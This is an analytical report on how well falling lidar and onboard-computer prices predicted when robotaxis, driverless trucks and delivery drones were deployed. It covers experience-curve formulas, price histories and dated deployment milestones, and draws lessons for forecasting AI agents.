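# How well falling sensor and computer costs predicted when driverless cars and drones were deployed, and what that means for forecasting AI agents

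## How a falling component price becomes a predicted deployment date

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers without a human driver. Driverless trucks carry freight, mostly on highway runs between depots, and delivery drones are small uncrewed aircraft that fly parcels, meals or medicines to customers. In each case, sensors, an onboard computer and software replace a paid human operator. This equipment was expensive during the 2010s, but its price was falling fast. Many forecasters argued that the price trend was enough to predict when the vehicles would be deployed, because companies would deploy them once the sensors and computers were cheap.

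Some of the vehicles are now in use, so we can check the old reasoning against events. Waymo (2026), the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reported nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles by February 2026. The check also matters for AI agents, which are AI models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools and limited supervision. The price of running AI models is falling too, and forecasters may be tempted to use it to predict when agents will spread.

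### What the machines carry

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from *J3016* (2021), a set of definitions from the engineering standards body SAE International. It divides driving into real-time subtasks such as steering, braking, watching the road, responding to what appears on it and planning manoeuvres. An automated driving system performs all of them. A car is driverless when nobody in it has the job of taking over. A car with a safety driver, an employee on board who is ready to intervene, is therefore not driverless, however rarely that person has to. A driverless car may still rely on remote assistance from staff who advise it or get it unstuck without driving it continuously.

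Every such system has an operating domain, meaning the places, speeds, weather and hours in which it may run by itself. Engineers call this the "operational design domain", which "describes when and where a feature is specifically designed to function" (*Driving Automation Definitions*). A robotaxi confined to one sunny suburb and one that covers a whole region in snow are both driverless, so the claim that robotaxis have "arrived" is ambiguous unless the operating domain is given.

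Waymo (2024) put 13 cameras, 4 lidars, 6 radars and microphones on its sixth-generation car, with overlapping views out to 500 metres. Cameras read colour and text, such as traffic lights and road signs. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses, building a three-dimensional picture out of points, and works in the dark. Radar tracks the distance, size and speed of objects and works well in rain and snow. Microphones pick up sirens, often before the car can see where they come from. The onboard computer combines the sensor data, identifies objects around the car, predicts how they will move and chooses a path. The views overlap so that lidar and radar can fill in when dirt or glare blinds a camera.

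Trucks need longer-range sensors than cars because they take longer to stop. Drones carry lighter equipment because every gram displaces cargo or battery. The most important distinction for drones is whether they fly beyond the operator's visual line of sight (BVLOS). A drone that must stay within sight needs a person nearby on every trip, which removes most of the saving.

### Two forms of cost curve

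A component cost curve plots the price of one part, such as a lidar or a processor, against time or against cumulative production, the total number of units ever made. Forecasters mostly use one of two formulas. In the simpler one, cost falls exponentially with time:

C(t) = C₀ e^(−rt)

C₀ is the cost at the start, t the number of years and r the rate of decline. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) calls this relationship a generalised Moore's law, after the trend in computer chips.

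The other formula is Wright's law, also called an experience curve. Theodore Wright proposed it in 1936 from a study of aircraft manufacture:

C = C₀ (Q/Q₀)^(−b)

Q is cumulative production, Q₀ is its starting value and b is a positive constant. Each doubling of Q multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), a saving of 1 − 2^(−b), whether production goes from one thousand units to two thousand or from one million to two million. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), Lafond, Bailey and colleagues estimated b at 0.380 for solar panels. Since 2^(−0.380) is about 0.77, each doubling saves about 23 per cent. A panel that costs $100 falls to $77 after one doubling, $59 after two and $45 after three.

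The constant differs widely between products. Lafond and colleagues' estimates imply a saving per doubling of about 5 per cent for wind turbines, 17 per cent for laser diodes and 44 per cent for transistors. A forecaster who applies the transistor rate to lidar, which is partly optics and precision assembly, will get a very different date from one who applies the laser diode rate.

When cumulative production grows at a steady rate g, the two formulas give the same curve, with r = b × g. For solar, b is 0.380 and g is 0.318 a year, so r is 0.121. That means the price falls by about 11 per cent a year, which matches the decline that Lafond and colleagues measured directly. Nagy and colleagues found that the two formulas also gave nearly the same results across 62 technologies. In their hindcast, which applied forecasting methods to past data and compared the results with what happened, Wright's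 law did best and the exponential was a close second.

That is a respectable record for predicting costs, but neither group asked whether a falling cost predicts when a product that uses the part will reach the public. The errors also grow the further ahead one forecasts. Suppose a forecaster fits an exponential to five yearly price changes for a product whose price is as volatile as that of solar panels. By the simplest error formula in Lafond and colleagues, a forecast ten years ahead will typically be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At their average rate of decline, solar prices take about seven years to fall by that much. Forty years of data would reduce the typical error to a factor of 1.7, but nobody in the 2010s had forty years of prices for automotive lidar.

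Wright's law is also hard to use for predicting deployment because it gives a part's cost only for a known level of production. Lafond and colleagues assumed in their hindcasts that future production was known. If robotaxi companies are the main buyers of a part, its future production depends on how many robotaxis there will be, which is what the forecast is trying to predict. The reasoning stops being circular when another market buys the part. Waymo, for example, attributes part of its lidar savings to industry-wide cost reductions as lidar spread into consumer cars.

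### From a price to a date

The inference from price to date has four steps:

1. Extrapolate the price of the sensors and computer.
2. Spread that price over the miles (or deliveries) the vehicle will complete, and add every other cost per mile.
3. Find the year in which the total falls below the cost of the human-operated service.
4. Call that year the deployment date.

In symbols, let L be the miles over which the operator spreads the price of the equipment, F all other costs per mile and H the cost per mile of the human-operated service. The driverless service becomes cheaper once C(t)/L + F is less than H. With an exponential price trend the crossing comes at

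t* = (1/r) × ln[ C₀ / (L × (H − F)) ]

In an invented example, a robotaxi's sensors and computer cost $100,000. The robotaxi runs for 300,000 miles, so this equipment adds 33 cents a mile. Other costs are 90 cents a mile, bringing the total to $1.23, compared with $1.10 for a human-driven ride. If the equipment's price falls with cumulative production as solar panel prices did, and cumulative production doubles every two years, the equipment will cost $59,000 after four years, or just under 20 cents a mile. That brings the robotaxi's total cost just below $1.10 a mile, so the forecaster predicts deployment in year four.

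The predicted date changes easily, mostly for reasons unrelated to the price of lidar. If other costs are $1.00 a mile instead of 90 cents, the robotaxi matches the human driver on cost in year nine instead of year four. At $1.10 or more, it never does, even with free sensors. If the car lasts 500,000 miles, the costs match on the first day.

Published forecasts have the same sensitivity. Arbib and Seba (2017), in *Rethinking Transportation 2020-2030*, assumed a vehicle life of 500,000 miles, so an extra $10,000 on the purchase price added only 2 cents a mile. The items in F are also easy to leave out. McKinsey's *The road to affordable autonomous mobility* includes maintenance, miles driven empty between passengers, and the expense of developing and validating the system, which is high per vehicle in a small fleet. McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010), in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity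 and Implications for the Future*, found a similar limit in an older technology, where the price of coal sets a minimum price for the electricity however cheap the power plant becomes.

Step two also needs a parts list, which changes from one model to the next. Waymo's previous robotaxi had 29 cameras and the new one has 13, according to The Next Web's *Waymo’s new Ojai robotaxi is cheaper to build, harder to break*. A curve for the price of one camera would not include the saving from using fewer cameras.

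### The premise that only price is missing

The predicted date can be wrong even if the arithmetic is right. Step four assumes that the service starts running in the year it becomes cheaper, which is true only if the system already works, its makers can show that it is safe, and the law allows it. The first three steps don't test any of these conditions.

Some cost estimates explicitly assume that the technology is ready. In *Autonomous Cars*, an analysis for the investment firm ARK Invest, Keeney (2014) calculated that Google could already match a private car's cost per mile with a robotaxi carrying $150,000 of equipment, "if prototypes were ready today". On that calculation, hardware prices were not keeping robotaxis off the road in 2014. Cheaper parts would make the service more attractive, but the prototypes had to be ready first.

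Arbib and Seba make the boldest general claim, that for products that start out better but more expensive than their rivals, cost curves make it "possible to predict when the disruption will take place". They were more careful about robotaxis, where they made the start depend on technological readiness and regulatory approval and assumed the year in which both would be in place. Johnson and Walker (2016), in *Peak Car Ownership*, treated cost parity with the private car as a tipping point for adoption, but discussed technology and regulation separately and took their launch year largely from company plans. Keeney (2017), in *Mobility-As-A-Service*, extrapolated the launch year from the distance Google's test cars drove between human interventions. These reports used the cost curve to predict how fast and how far robotaxis would spread, but took the starting date from elsewhere. A wrong launch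 year therefore does not necessarily mean that the cost curve failed, though it does show how much the forecast depended on that separate starting date.

The premise also assumes that the part's required performance stays the same. McNerney and colleagues warn that an extrapolation may hold only while the product faces fixed performance criteria, and that new demands, such as higher safety, can break the trend. Coal plants became cheaper to build until about 1970 and then more expensive, partly because of pollution controls. A lidar good enough for a demonstration on an empty road may not be good enough for a driverless car at night in heavy spray. If the required specification keeps rising, the price of last year's model is the wrong price to extrapolate.

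### Rival explanations and the terms of the test

Three other barriers could have set the deployment dates. The first is reliability in rare situations. Driving has a long tail of situations that are each rare but together cause a large share of failures, so a system that handles ordinary traffic well may still be years from handling the rest. The second is safety validation, which means gathering enough evidence to show that a system is safe enough to release. This is a separate barrier because a car can be safe before anyone can demonstrate it. The third is regulation, such as a ban, a missing permit or, for drones, a rule against routine flight beyond the operator's visual line of sight (BVLOS).

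What needs identifying is the binding constraint, the barrier whose removal would have brought deployment forward. Each candidate should leave different traces.

| Candidate | What should appear if it was binding | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Component cost | Firms with working, permitted systems wait for cheaper parts, then launch soon after the crossing | Long delays after the crossing, or launches while the equipment is still expensive |
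| Reliability in rare situations | Safety drivers stay on after parts become cheap; easy operating domains open first | Firms hold back systems that already cope with rare events |
| Safety validation | A long gap between good performance and driverless release, which firms spend collecting evidence | Firms release as soon as performance is good enough |
| Regulation | The same system launches where the law permits it and waits elsewhere | No launch in places that have permitted it for years |

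Different barriers can also limit deployment at different stages, so the test has to separate two milestones. First service is the first driverless service open to the public, and scale is a stated share or volume of the market. A company with patient investors can open a service at a loss, and McKinsey expects early robotaxis to cost more than ride-hailing with a driver. If a service launches before the crossing, the crossing year fails as a forecast of first service, but cost could still determine when deployment reaches scale.

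A match between falling prices and deployment dates is not enough to show that the method works. Deployment can itself make parts cheap by increasing production, which lowers cost through Wright's law. Better evidence would be a firm that had a reliable, validated and legal system but kept it off the road until the price fell. Services that cross the threshold earlier should also launch earlier. Because the error on a ten-year price forecast can amount to seven years of decline, a loose match is weak evidence, and the method must predict dates more accurately than a forecaster who never looked at prices.

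## Collecting the price history of sensors and onboard computers

The formula for the crossing date uses a starting price and a yearly rate of decline. A forecaster has to piece both together from price lists, press releases, interviews and company accounts, which describe different products sold on different terms. Lidar is a good place to start because it was among the most expensive parts of an early driverless car and its price has since fallen a great deal.

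### Lidar from $80,000 to $200

The series usually begins with the HDL-64E, a spinning sensor with 64 laser beams that the Californian company Velodyne introduced in 2007. Google mounted it on the roofs of its test cars. Mobility Engineering's *Lower-Cost Lidar Is Key to Self-Driving Future* gives 2015 prices of about $80,000 for the HDL-64E, about $40,000 for Velodyne's 32-beam model and $8,000 for the Puck, a small 16-beam model.

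In January 2017 Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, said that a top lidar had cost "upwards of $75,000" a few years earlier and that Waymo had cut this by more than 90 per cent (The Drive, *Google’s Self-Driving Car Arm Waymo Cuts Lidar Prices by 90 Percent*). That implies a cost to Waymo of less than $7,500. A year later Velodyne halved the price of its Puck lidar to $4,000 (Vision Systems Design, *Velodyne drops LIDAR cost with eye toward autonomous vehicle deployment*, 2018).

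The lowest prices come from China. Hesai, a Shanghai company that leads the world market for automotive lidar, began mass production of a $200 model, the ATX, in 2025. KrASIA's *China LiDAR maker Hesai looks to prove Musk wrong* traces the ATX to a 2022 project with a target price of $500. Hesai got below that by making its own lasers, receivers and drivers.

A drop from $75,000 to $200 is a fall by a factor of 375. The yearly decline is 1 − e^(−r), where r is the natural logarithm of 375, or 5.93, divided by the number of years between the two prices. The result depends heavily on which year the forecaster assigns to the $75,000 price.

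| Year given to the $75,000 price | Years to 2025 | Yearly decline | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 18 | 28% | 7.0 years |
| 2012 | 13 | 37% | 5.1 years |
| 2016 | 9 | 48% | 3.5 years |

All three years are defensible. Velodyne launched the sensor in 2007, Waymo stopped using Velodyne's lidar in 2012, according to Rao (2017) in *New Technology May Help Self-Driving Cars See Better*, and 2016 was the last full year before Krafcik's announcement. But a tenfold fall would take twice as long at the first rate as at the last. Krafcik's "a few years ago" is also too vague to fix the annual rate. DeGrasse (2017), in *LiDAR sensors could make driverless cars affordable*, wrote in the same week that lidar cost about $7,500, a tenth of its price eight years before. A 90 per cent fall over eight years is 25 per cent a year, while over three years it would be 54 per cent a year.

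The remedy is to date each price from when customers could buy at that price, and to plot every price instead of drawing a line from the first to the last. A smooth rate of decline also hides sudden drops. The Puck lidar sensor, for example, cost $8,000 in both 2015 and 2017, then fell to $4,000.

### Adjusting for quality and for the number of sensors

Mobility Engineering describes the step from the $80,000 sensor to the $8,000 Puck as a tenfold price drop in seven years, but the Puck has a quarter of the beams. The price per beam fell from $1,250 to $500, or 12 per cent a year, compared with 28 per cent a year for the price per sensor. The smaller 32-beam model cost $1,250 a beam, the same as the $80,000 sensor.

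Beams are only a rough measure of quality, since range, accuracy, field of view and durability also matter. A better adjustment for quality would fix a specification, such as detecting a dark object at 200 metres all the way round the car, and record the cheapest equipment that meets it each year. Austin Russell, the founder of the lidar maker Luminar, told Rao that "with price going down, performance will go down", and that the best competing sensors could detect dark objects only within 35 metres. He was selling an expensive sensor and declined to give a source for the 35-metre figure. Still, a price curve from the HDL-64E to the ATX compares two different products. The HDL-64E scanned in every direction from the roof of a test car. Carmakers buy the ATX mainly for driver assistance, where a human is still driving, and Hesai sells separate blind-spot lidars to cover the areas it misses.

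A forecast of cost per mile depends on the price of all the sensors on the vehicle. Rao wrote that most autonomous cars needed at least two lidars, which at $75,000 each comes to $150,000. Baidu, the Chinese search company that also runs robotaxis, uses a lidar priced at about $276 on its RT6 car, according to MacroPolo's *Autonomous Driving* (2024). Lidar makes up just over 7 per cent of that car's $30,000 cost, or about $2,200, which is the price of eight sensors. So the price of one lidar fell by a factor of about 270, while the price of the set fell by a factor of about 68, or 34 if the early car carried only its single roof sensor. Driver-assistance cars are also moving towards several lidars each. Bamboo Works' *Hesai hits 2025 profit target one quarter ahead of schedule* puts three to six lidars, worth $500 to $1,000 in total, on each car at Level 3, where the car drives itself in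 some conditions and a person takes over when asked.

### List prices, achieved prices and costs

In 2025 a forecaster could find at least four prices for "a lidar", each measuring something different. KrASIA described prices above $10,000 as typical and gave an asking price of $200 for one model, the ATX. CleanTechnica's *Lidar's Wicked Cost Drop* quoted a vice president of the carmaker Geely, a large buyer, as saying that a unit had once cost 30,000 yuan and now cost around 1,000 ($138). Hesai (2025) reported third-quarter revenue of $111.7 million on 441,398 lidars, which averages $253 across all the lidars it sold. The Geely comparison has no starting date, so it can't be used to calculate a yearly rate of decline.

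Averages from company accounts are the best of these for a time series, because they reflect what customers paid, but they depend on which revenue is counted. Hesai earned 978 million yuan from lidar in the third quarter of 2026, according to *第三季度营收同比增长34.3%，激光雷达出货量同比增长超六成* (刘, 2026). Its stock exchange filing, *内幕消息截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (Hesai, 2026), lists shipments of 729,673 units, so the average price was 1,340 yuan, or about $200. Dividing the company's total revenue by the same number gives $218, which is too high because that revenue includes the motor modules Hesai now also sells for robots.

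A company's average price can also fall because customers switch to cheaper models. Dolphin Research, an analyst service, put Hesai's average price in the third quarter of 2025 at 1,790 yuan, 52 per cent lower than a year earlier. Much of the fall came from customers switching to the ATX from an older model, the AT128, which cost several times as much. The average could have halved without any change in either model's price. The size of a fall also depends on the currency used to measure it. Between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, the average fell by 25 per cent in yuan but only about 20 per cent in dollars, because the yuan had risen.

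Price and cost can also diverge. Waymo's 90 per cent refers to what it spent on its own sensor, so it doesn't belong in the same series as Velodyne's list prices. Hesai's gross margin was 41 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, which suggests that its lidars, sold at an average of $200, cost somewhere near $120 each to make. Lafond and colleagues wanted unit costs for 51 products but often had only prices, which can fall faster or slower than costs when a company prices low to win a market. They also corrected their solar prices for inflation. The lidar figures here are uncorrected, so they slightly understate the real decline.

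### The $250 lidar of 2016

The most damaging error is to record an announced price as if it had been achieved. In 2015 Louay Eldada, who ran the Californian start-up Quanergy, promised a $100 lidar by 2018. That December, LiDAR News' *Affordable LiDAR Technology* (2015) reported that the company would release a $250 sensor the next month.

Quanergy presented the sensor, called the S3, at the Consumer Electronics Show in January 2016. Laser Focus World's *Quanergy Announces $250 Solid-State LIDAR for Cars, Robots, and More* (2016) gave the price as $250 or less "in production volume". Geo Week News' *Quanergy’s Solid-State LiDAR* (2016) added that the device was a prototype and that carmakers could expect the final version at the end of 2017. The website Driverless later specified the volume, about 100,000 units, but still wrote of the sensor's "imminent arrival". The Drive's later article,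 *Velodyne’s Cheap New Solid-State Lidar Could Redefine the Self-Driving Car Game*, left out these qualifications and said Quanergy had "launched its $250 S3".

The sensor also fell short on performance. Eldada conceded in a 2018 interview for Bloomberg's *How a Billion-Dollar Autonomous Vehicle Startup Lost Its Way* that the sensor shown in 2016 "didn't meet spec". By then its official range was 150 metres, measured on highly reflective objects, while a common benchmark for highway driving was 200 metres. He showed Bloomberg's reporter an S3 working in a conference room about 12 metres long but declined to demonstrate it outdoors, citing a firmware update. Quanergy filed for bankruptcy ten months after its stock market debut, according to Bloomberg's *The SPAC Fad Is Ending in a Pile of Bankruptcies* (2023).

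One such point can badly distort a curve. A line from $75,000 in 2012 to the $4,000 Puck in 2018 falls by 39 per cent a year, while one from the same start to $250 in 2016 falls by 76 per cent. Quanergy was not alone in its optimism. Velodyne was aiming for a price in the "mid- to lower-$100s by 2018", Fortune (2016) reported. In 2018 the research firm IHS Markit put lidar at around $6,000 and expected $250 once mass production started the following year, according to Transport Topics' *Peter Thiel-Backed Autonomous Car Supplier Slashing Costs, Scaling Up*. Axios' *Making Lidar cheaper* (2017) was more cautious, noting that no one knew what lidar would cost at scale.

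Before adding a price to the series, a forecaster should check whether an ordinary customer can order the part, how many units the price assumes, and whether anyone outside the company has measured the part's performance. Quanergy's $250 price failed all three checks in January 2016, and a forecaster could have learned this from that month's trade press.

### Onboard computers

Prices for car computers are harder to find. Waymo and Tesla design their own chips, as MacroPolo describes, so those chips have no market price. Carmakers negotiate the prices of other chips privately. Public comparisons tend to be dramatic but imprecise.

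The best-known price comparison is probably Tony Seba's. *Disruption of Transportation* (Seba 2017), prepared for a talk to California's transport commission, compares ASCI Red, a supercomputer at Sandia National Laboratories, with Nvidia's Drive PX 2, a computer for self-driving cars. ASCI Red cost $46 million, drew 850 kilowatts and performed one trillion calculations a second (one teraflop). Seba lists the Nvidia unit at 8 teraflops, 250 watts and about $600. On these figures, the price of a teraflop fell from $46 million to $75, a factor of about 613,000 (his slide has 653,000). That is a fall of 54 per cent a year from 2000, Seba's date for the supercomputer.

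Steady progress in chips accounts for less than half of that fall. On another slide, Seba has Moore's law improving computing by 41.4 per cent a year, which compounds to a factor of about 360 over 17 years. The rest of the factor of 613,000 comes from comparing a one-off machine that filled a room with a part made in quantity. The calculations also differ, because supercomputer ratings use 64-bit arithmetic, while car computers mostly work with shorter, less precise numbers that need less circuitry. Seba also didn't say whether the $600 covered the chips or the complete unit, or how many a customer had to buy.

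The 41.4 per cent is a yearly gain in performance. If the price stays constant, each calculation becomes 29 per cent cheaper a year, since 1/1.414 is 0.707. A forecaster who mistakes 41 per cent for the yearly price decline will expect a tenfold fall in 4.4 years instead of 6.6. In their report for RethinkX, Arbib and Seba quote improvement rates of this kind for computing, batteries and solar panels, and acknowledge that the rates change. Lithium-ion batteries, for example, improved by 14 per cent a year for about 15 years and then by about 20 per cent a year.

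Cheaper calculations did not guarantee a cheaper computer, because developers kept using more calculations. Seba's slides list Xavier, the Nvidia chip due at the end of 2017, at 20 teraflops, two and a half times the Drive PX 2. Nvidia rates its later car chips, Orin and Thor, at about 254 trillion and 1,000 trillion operations a second, but those figures are for low-precision arithmetic and are not comparable with Seba's. If the price of a calculation halves in two years while the car comes to need two and a half times as many, the computer costs 25 per cent more. The price history should therefore track the price of the whole computer a car needs in each year.

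Sensors and onboard computers also add costs elsewhere in the car. An electric robotaxi runs its computer from the battery, and MacroPolo notes that a system draining 15 to 20 per cent of the charge every hour would force a redesign around a larger battery pack. Software is a further cost. Arbib and Seba allowed $2,500 a vehicle for the operating system in 2021, about four times Seba's price for the Nvidia unit.

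### Whole vehicles

Because parts lists change, a cost series for complete vehicles would be more useful than one for any single component. The available figures don't form such a series, because some are company announcements, others are outsiders' estimates, and they cover different things.

| Vehicle | Figure | What it covers | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, fifth generation | $12,700 | Sensors | Outside estimate, 2024 |
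| Tesla | $400 | Sensors (eight cameras) | Outside estimate, 2024 |
| Tesla Cybercab | $30,000 | Whole vehicle | Company target |
| Baidu RT6 | $30,000 | Whole vehicle | Company announcement |

The Waymo and Tesla rows come from Contrary Research's *Cameras Versus Lidar in Austin* (2025), published by an investment firm, and the RT6 row comes from MacroPolo. Waymo's $12,700 excludes the Jaguar itself, the computer, and the work of fitting everything together, so it doesn't show that a Waymo costs less than half as much as an RT6.

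The estimate for Waymo is also hard to reconcile with Krafcik's claim. The fifth-generation car has five lidars, which at $7,500 each would cost $37,500, three times the estimate for the entire sensor set. Waymo's lidars may have become much cheaper after 2017, most of the five may be cheap short-range units, or the estimate may be too low. We can't tell which from public data, so the estimate needs a wide margin of error.

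Waymo's parts list for the sixth generation has 16 fewer cameras and one fewer lidar than the fifth. This is firmer evidence than the estimate, but it shows only the direction of the change. Tesla's eight cameras cost $400, or $50 each. At that price, removing 16 cameras would save Waymo $800, though its cameras may well cost more. Even the full $12,300 gap between the two sensor sets adds only about 4 cents a mile for a car that runs 300,000 miles.

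### How accurately cost curves forecast cost

Given a clean series, the remaining question is how far to trust its extension. Lafond and colleagues tested this on 51 products, from transistors and solar panels to beer and industrial chemicals. They took every run of six years in each product's history, fitted the trend, forecast the later years up to 20 years ahead, and compared each forecast with the actual cost. They then checked whether the misses were as large as theory predicted. For a simple exponential trend, the expected squared error in the logarithm of cost is

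E² = K² (τ + τ²/m)

K is the volatility of the yearly changes, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of yearly changes used to fit the trend. The term τ represents future shocks, which accumulate each year. The term τ²/m represents error in the estimated trend, which has a larger effect the further the trend is extrapolated. With five yearly changes, the two terms are equal at five years ahead, and the trend error is larger after that.

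Lidar has no long, consistent record from which to measure K, so a forecaster has to borrow it from similar products. The choice matters. Using the volatilities in Lafond and colleagues and m = 5, the typical error, as a multiple in either direction, is:

| Product | K | Five years ahead | Ten years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 0.153 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Laser diodes | 0.202 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
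| Transistors | 0.240 | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| Memory chips (DRAM) | 0.383 | 3.4 | 8.1 |

About one forecast in three should miss by more than this. Shocks also tend to carry over from one year to the next, and allowing for that raises the ten-year figure for laser diodes from 3.0 to about 3.6.

Across the 51 products, the actual errors were about the size the theory predicts. Wright's law did slightly better than the plain exponential trend at the longest horizons, though this result rests on few forecasts. A 2008 test by Alberth had found Wright's law far better. Lafond and colleagues attribute the smaller gap in their results to steadily growing cumulative production, which makes the two formulas agree. Their sample makes both methods look more accurate than they are, because it comes from published experience curves and includes only products with a significant rate of improvement. Someone forecasting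 the price of a new part can't know in advance that it will improve at a significant rate.

Lidar prices allow a rough out-of-sample test. In 2015 a forecaster could have extrapolated from Mobility Engineering's two prices, $80,000 in 2007 and $8,000 seven years later, to get about $2,150 for 2018 and $215 for 2025. Velodyne's Puck cost $4,000 in January 2018, and Hesai's average price in the third quarter of 2025 was about $250. For 2018, this crude trend came much closer than the manufacturers, who had promised $100 to $250. Some of the accuracy was luck, because if lidar prices were as volatile as those of laser diodes, anything from roughly $70 to $700 would have been an ordinary result for 2025. Changes in the product also helped, since the original tenfold fall came partly from moving to a less capable sensor, and buyers kept moving to different sensors afterwards.

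The manufacturers' price promises look more accurate when read as forecasts for a given production volume rather than a given date. Velodyne had sold only about a thousand lidars by 2015, and Mobility Engineering expected the price to come down with production in the millions, for which there was almost no demand. Hesai had sold over a million by 2025, when its new model cost $200. That increase in volume is about ten doublings, so a fall from $8,000 to $200 works out at roughly 31 per cent per doubling. This rate is probably too high, because it ignores other manufacturers' output, but it lies between the rates for laser diodes and transistors. IHS Markit's forecast of $250 in mass production was therefore about right on price, but the volume arrived some six years later than it expected.

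The faster a price falls, the less an error in price shifts the estimated date of a crossing, because the error in years is the error in price divided by r. At the 28 per cent a year that the 2015 forecaster would have used, a threefold error in price moves the crossing by 3.3 years, compared with about seven years for the typical error in a ten-year forecast of solar panel prices.

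## Deciding what counts as deployment and dating it for road vehicles

Even a forecaster who predicts the crossing date to within three years needs a specific event to compare it with. "Deployment" can mean anything from a test car driving in traffic to driverless cars doing a measurable share of all driving, and these events can be more than a decade apart. Eight milestones cover most of this range.

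| Milestone | First reached |
|---|---|
| Public-road demonstration | Google, California, by 2010; with no driver on board, Austin, 2015 |
| Paid rides with a safety driver | Aptiv and Lyft, Las Vegas, May 2018; Waymo, Phoenix suburbs, December 2018 |
| Paid driverless rides for selected users | Waymo, Phoenix suburbs, October 2020 |
| Driverless service open to all | Waymo, Phoenix suburbs, late 2020 |
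| 1,000 vehicles run by one operator | Waymo, by May 2025 |
| 1% of a city's trips | Probably San Francisco, 2025 or 2026, counting only car trips inside the city |
| 1% of national miles | Not reached (about 0.01% in the United States) |
| A driverless car that a person can buy | Not reached |

Demonstrations are a poor test of deployment because they come so early that, by this measure, driverless cars arrived before many of the forecasts about them were made. In 1995 a minivan from Carnegie Mellon University steered itself for about 98 per cent of a drive across the United States, while researchers worked the pedals. By 2010 Google's cars were driving themselves through Californian traffic with a person at the wheel, and in October 2015 one of them carried a blind man, Steve Mahan, through Austin with nobody else on board.

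A fare shows that customers value the ride. But if a safety driver is on board, the company still pays a person for every car, so it has not yet made the saving that the cost-curve argument depends on. Waymo began its commercial service with safety drivers in December 2018. Aptiv, a car-parts company, had been carrying Lyft's customers around Las Vegas for a fare since May that year.

Remote assistance does not disqualify a service from counting as deployed, though some people think it should. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, objected to the usual label: "It is not autonomous driving" (quoted in Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo's remote staff helped its Californian cars 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, about four times per hundred rides (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling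 Up*). This help takes labour, but much less than one driver per car.

### Selected users and everyone else

Operators usually admit riders in stages, and any stage could be counted as the launch. In 2019, Waymo gave driverless rides to selected members of its test programme. On 8 October 2020, it opened them to its existing customers in about 50 square miles of suburban Phoenix, then over the following weeks to anyone with the app. In San Francisco, the same expansion took ten months, from August 2023 to June 2024.

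Waymo opened its service in Dallas and Houston to people on an interest list in February 2026, and to everyone in August. By then nearly 150,000 people from the list had ridden in Dallas and more than 100,000 in Houston, so "selected users" can include a large share of the likely customers.

Driverless deployment in San Diego has three possible dates within a few months. In July 2026 Waymo said it would soon start driverless rides there for employees. It took its first public riders on 1 September, and on 14 October it let anyone in the city hail a car. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) described the September stage both as a gradual opening to people who had signed up and as public access.

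Company statements need the same care. In July 2026 Waymo wrote of "over 10 cities where anyone can simply download an app" and ride. It served 11 cities at the time, but according to its later posts, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio did not open to everyone until August or October, so the true number was at most eight. A forecaster who wants the "open to all" date should look for the first day anyone could download the app and get a ride.

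### The record by operator

The next table dates driverless service for outside customers, whether or not the operator limited who could ride.

| Operator | Date | Place | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | October 2020 | Phoenix suburbs | Paid |
| Cruise (General Motors) | February 2022 | San Francisco | Free, then paid from June 2022; stopped in October 2023 |
| Baidu Apollo Go | August 2022 | Wuhan and Chongqing | Paid; five cars in each city, daytime only |
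| Pony.ai | 2023 | Beijing | Paid; one suburban district |
| Aurora (trucks) | April 2025 | Dallas to Houston | Paid freight |
| Zoox (Amazon) | September 2025 | Las Vegas | Free at first |
| WeRide | November 2025 | Abu Dhabi | Paid, through Uber; its first driverless service outside China |
| Tesla | January 2026 | Austin | Paid; only some of its cars |

Waymo offered paid driverless rides only in Phoenix for almost three years before adding San Francisco. It then opened its Los Angeles service to everyone in November 2024 and entered Austin and Atlanta in 2025. Electrek lists six cities with commercial service in early 2026, the newest being Miami, which opened in January. Eight months later, Waymo had commercial service in 14 cities.

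Tesla's robotaxi deployment is often dated to June 2025, when the company began selling rides in Austin to invited customers. An employee sat in the front passenger seat, ready to stop the car. That employee was a safety driver under the definition used here. Tesla removed the employee from some cars in January 2026.

Aurora is a harder case. It began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody at the wheel in late April 2025. Within about three weeks it put an observer in the driver's seat at the request of Paccar, which makes the trucks. Aurora said the observer would not drive. If so, the trucks were still driverless, but Aurora was again paying someone to sit in them, so they no longer counted as deployed for a forecast about labour costs. By October 2025 Aurora's trucks had covered about 100,000 driverless miles, roughly what one long-haul truck covers in a year.

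Trucks also had early demonstrations. Otto, a start-up owned by Uber, moved a load of beer 120 miles down a Colorado interstate in October 2016 with the driver in the sleeping berth. TuSimple ran a truck 80 miles through Arizona with nobody on board in December 2021, and later closed its American business without offering a regular driverless service.

### Where things stood in late 2026

Waymo's fleet is easiest to count from its recalls. Two recalls in November each covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). A recall in June had covered more than 3,800 (Dent, 2026, *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*), and Oh, in Sherwood News, gave a figure of more than 3,000 for December 2025. A recall includes every vehicle with the faulty software, so the number carrying passengers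 on a given day is smaller.

Published counts of Waymo's cities differ. In the same week of November, Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, counted 13 operating areas, and Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, counted 15 metro areas. Part of the difference may come from Las Vegas, where Waymo still limited who could ride, or from San José, which some lists merge with San Francisco.

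Weekly rides are the most important measure of scale. Waymo said in its *2025 year in review* (2025) that it was on a path to one million rides a week by the end of 2026. Its earlier growth made this plausible. Oh traces weekly paid rides from 50,000 in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026, a tenfold rise in 22 months. At that pace, weekly rides double about every six and a half months and would have reached one million in October 2026.

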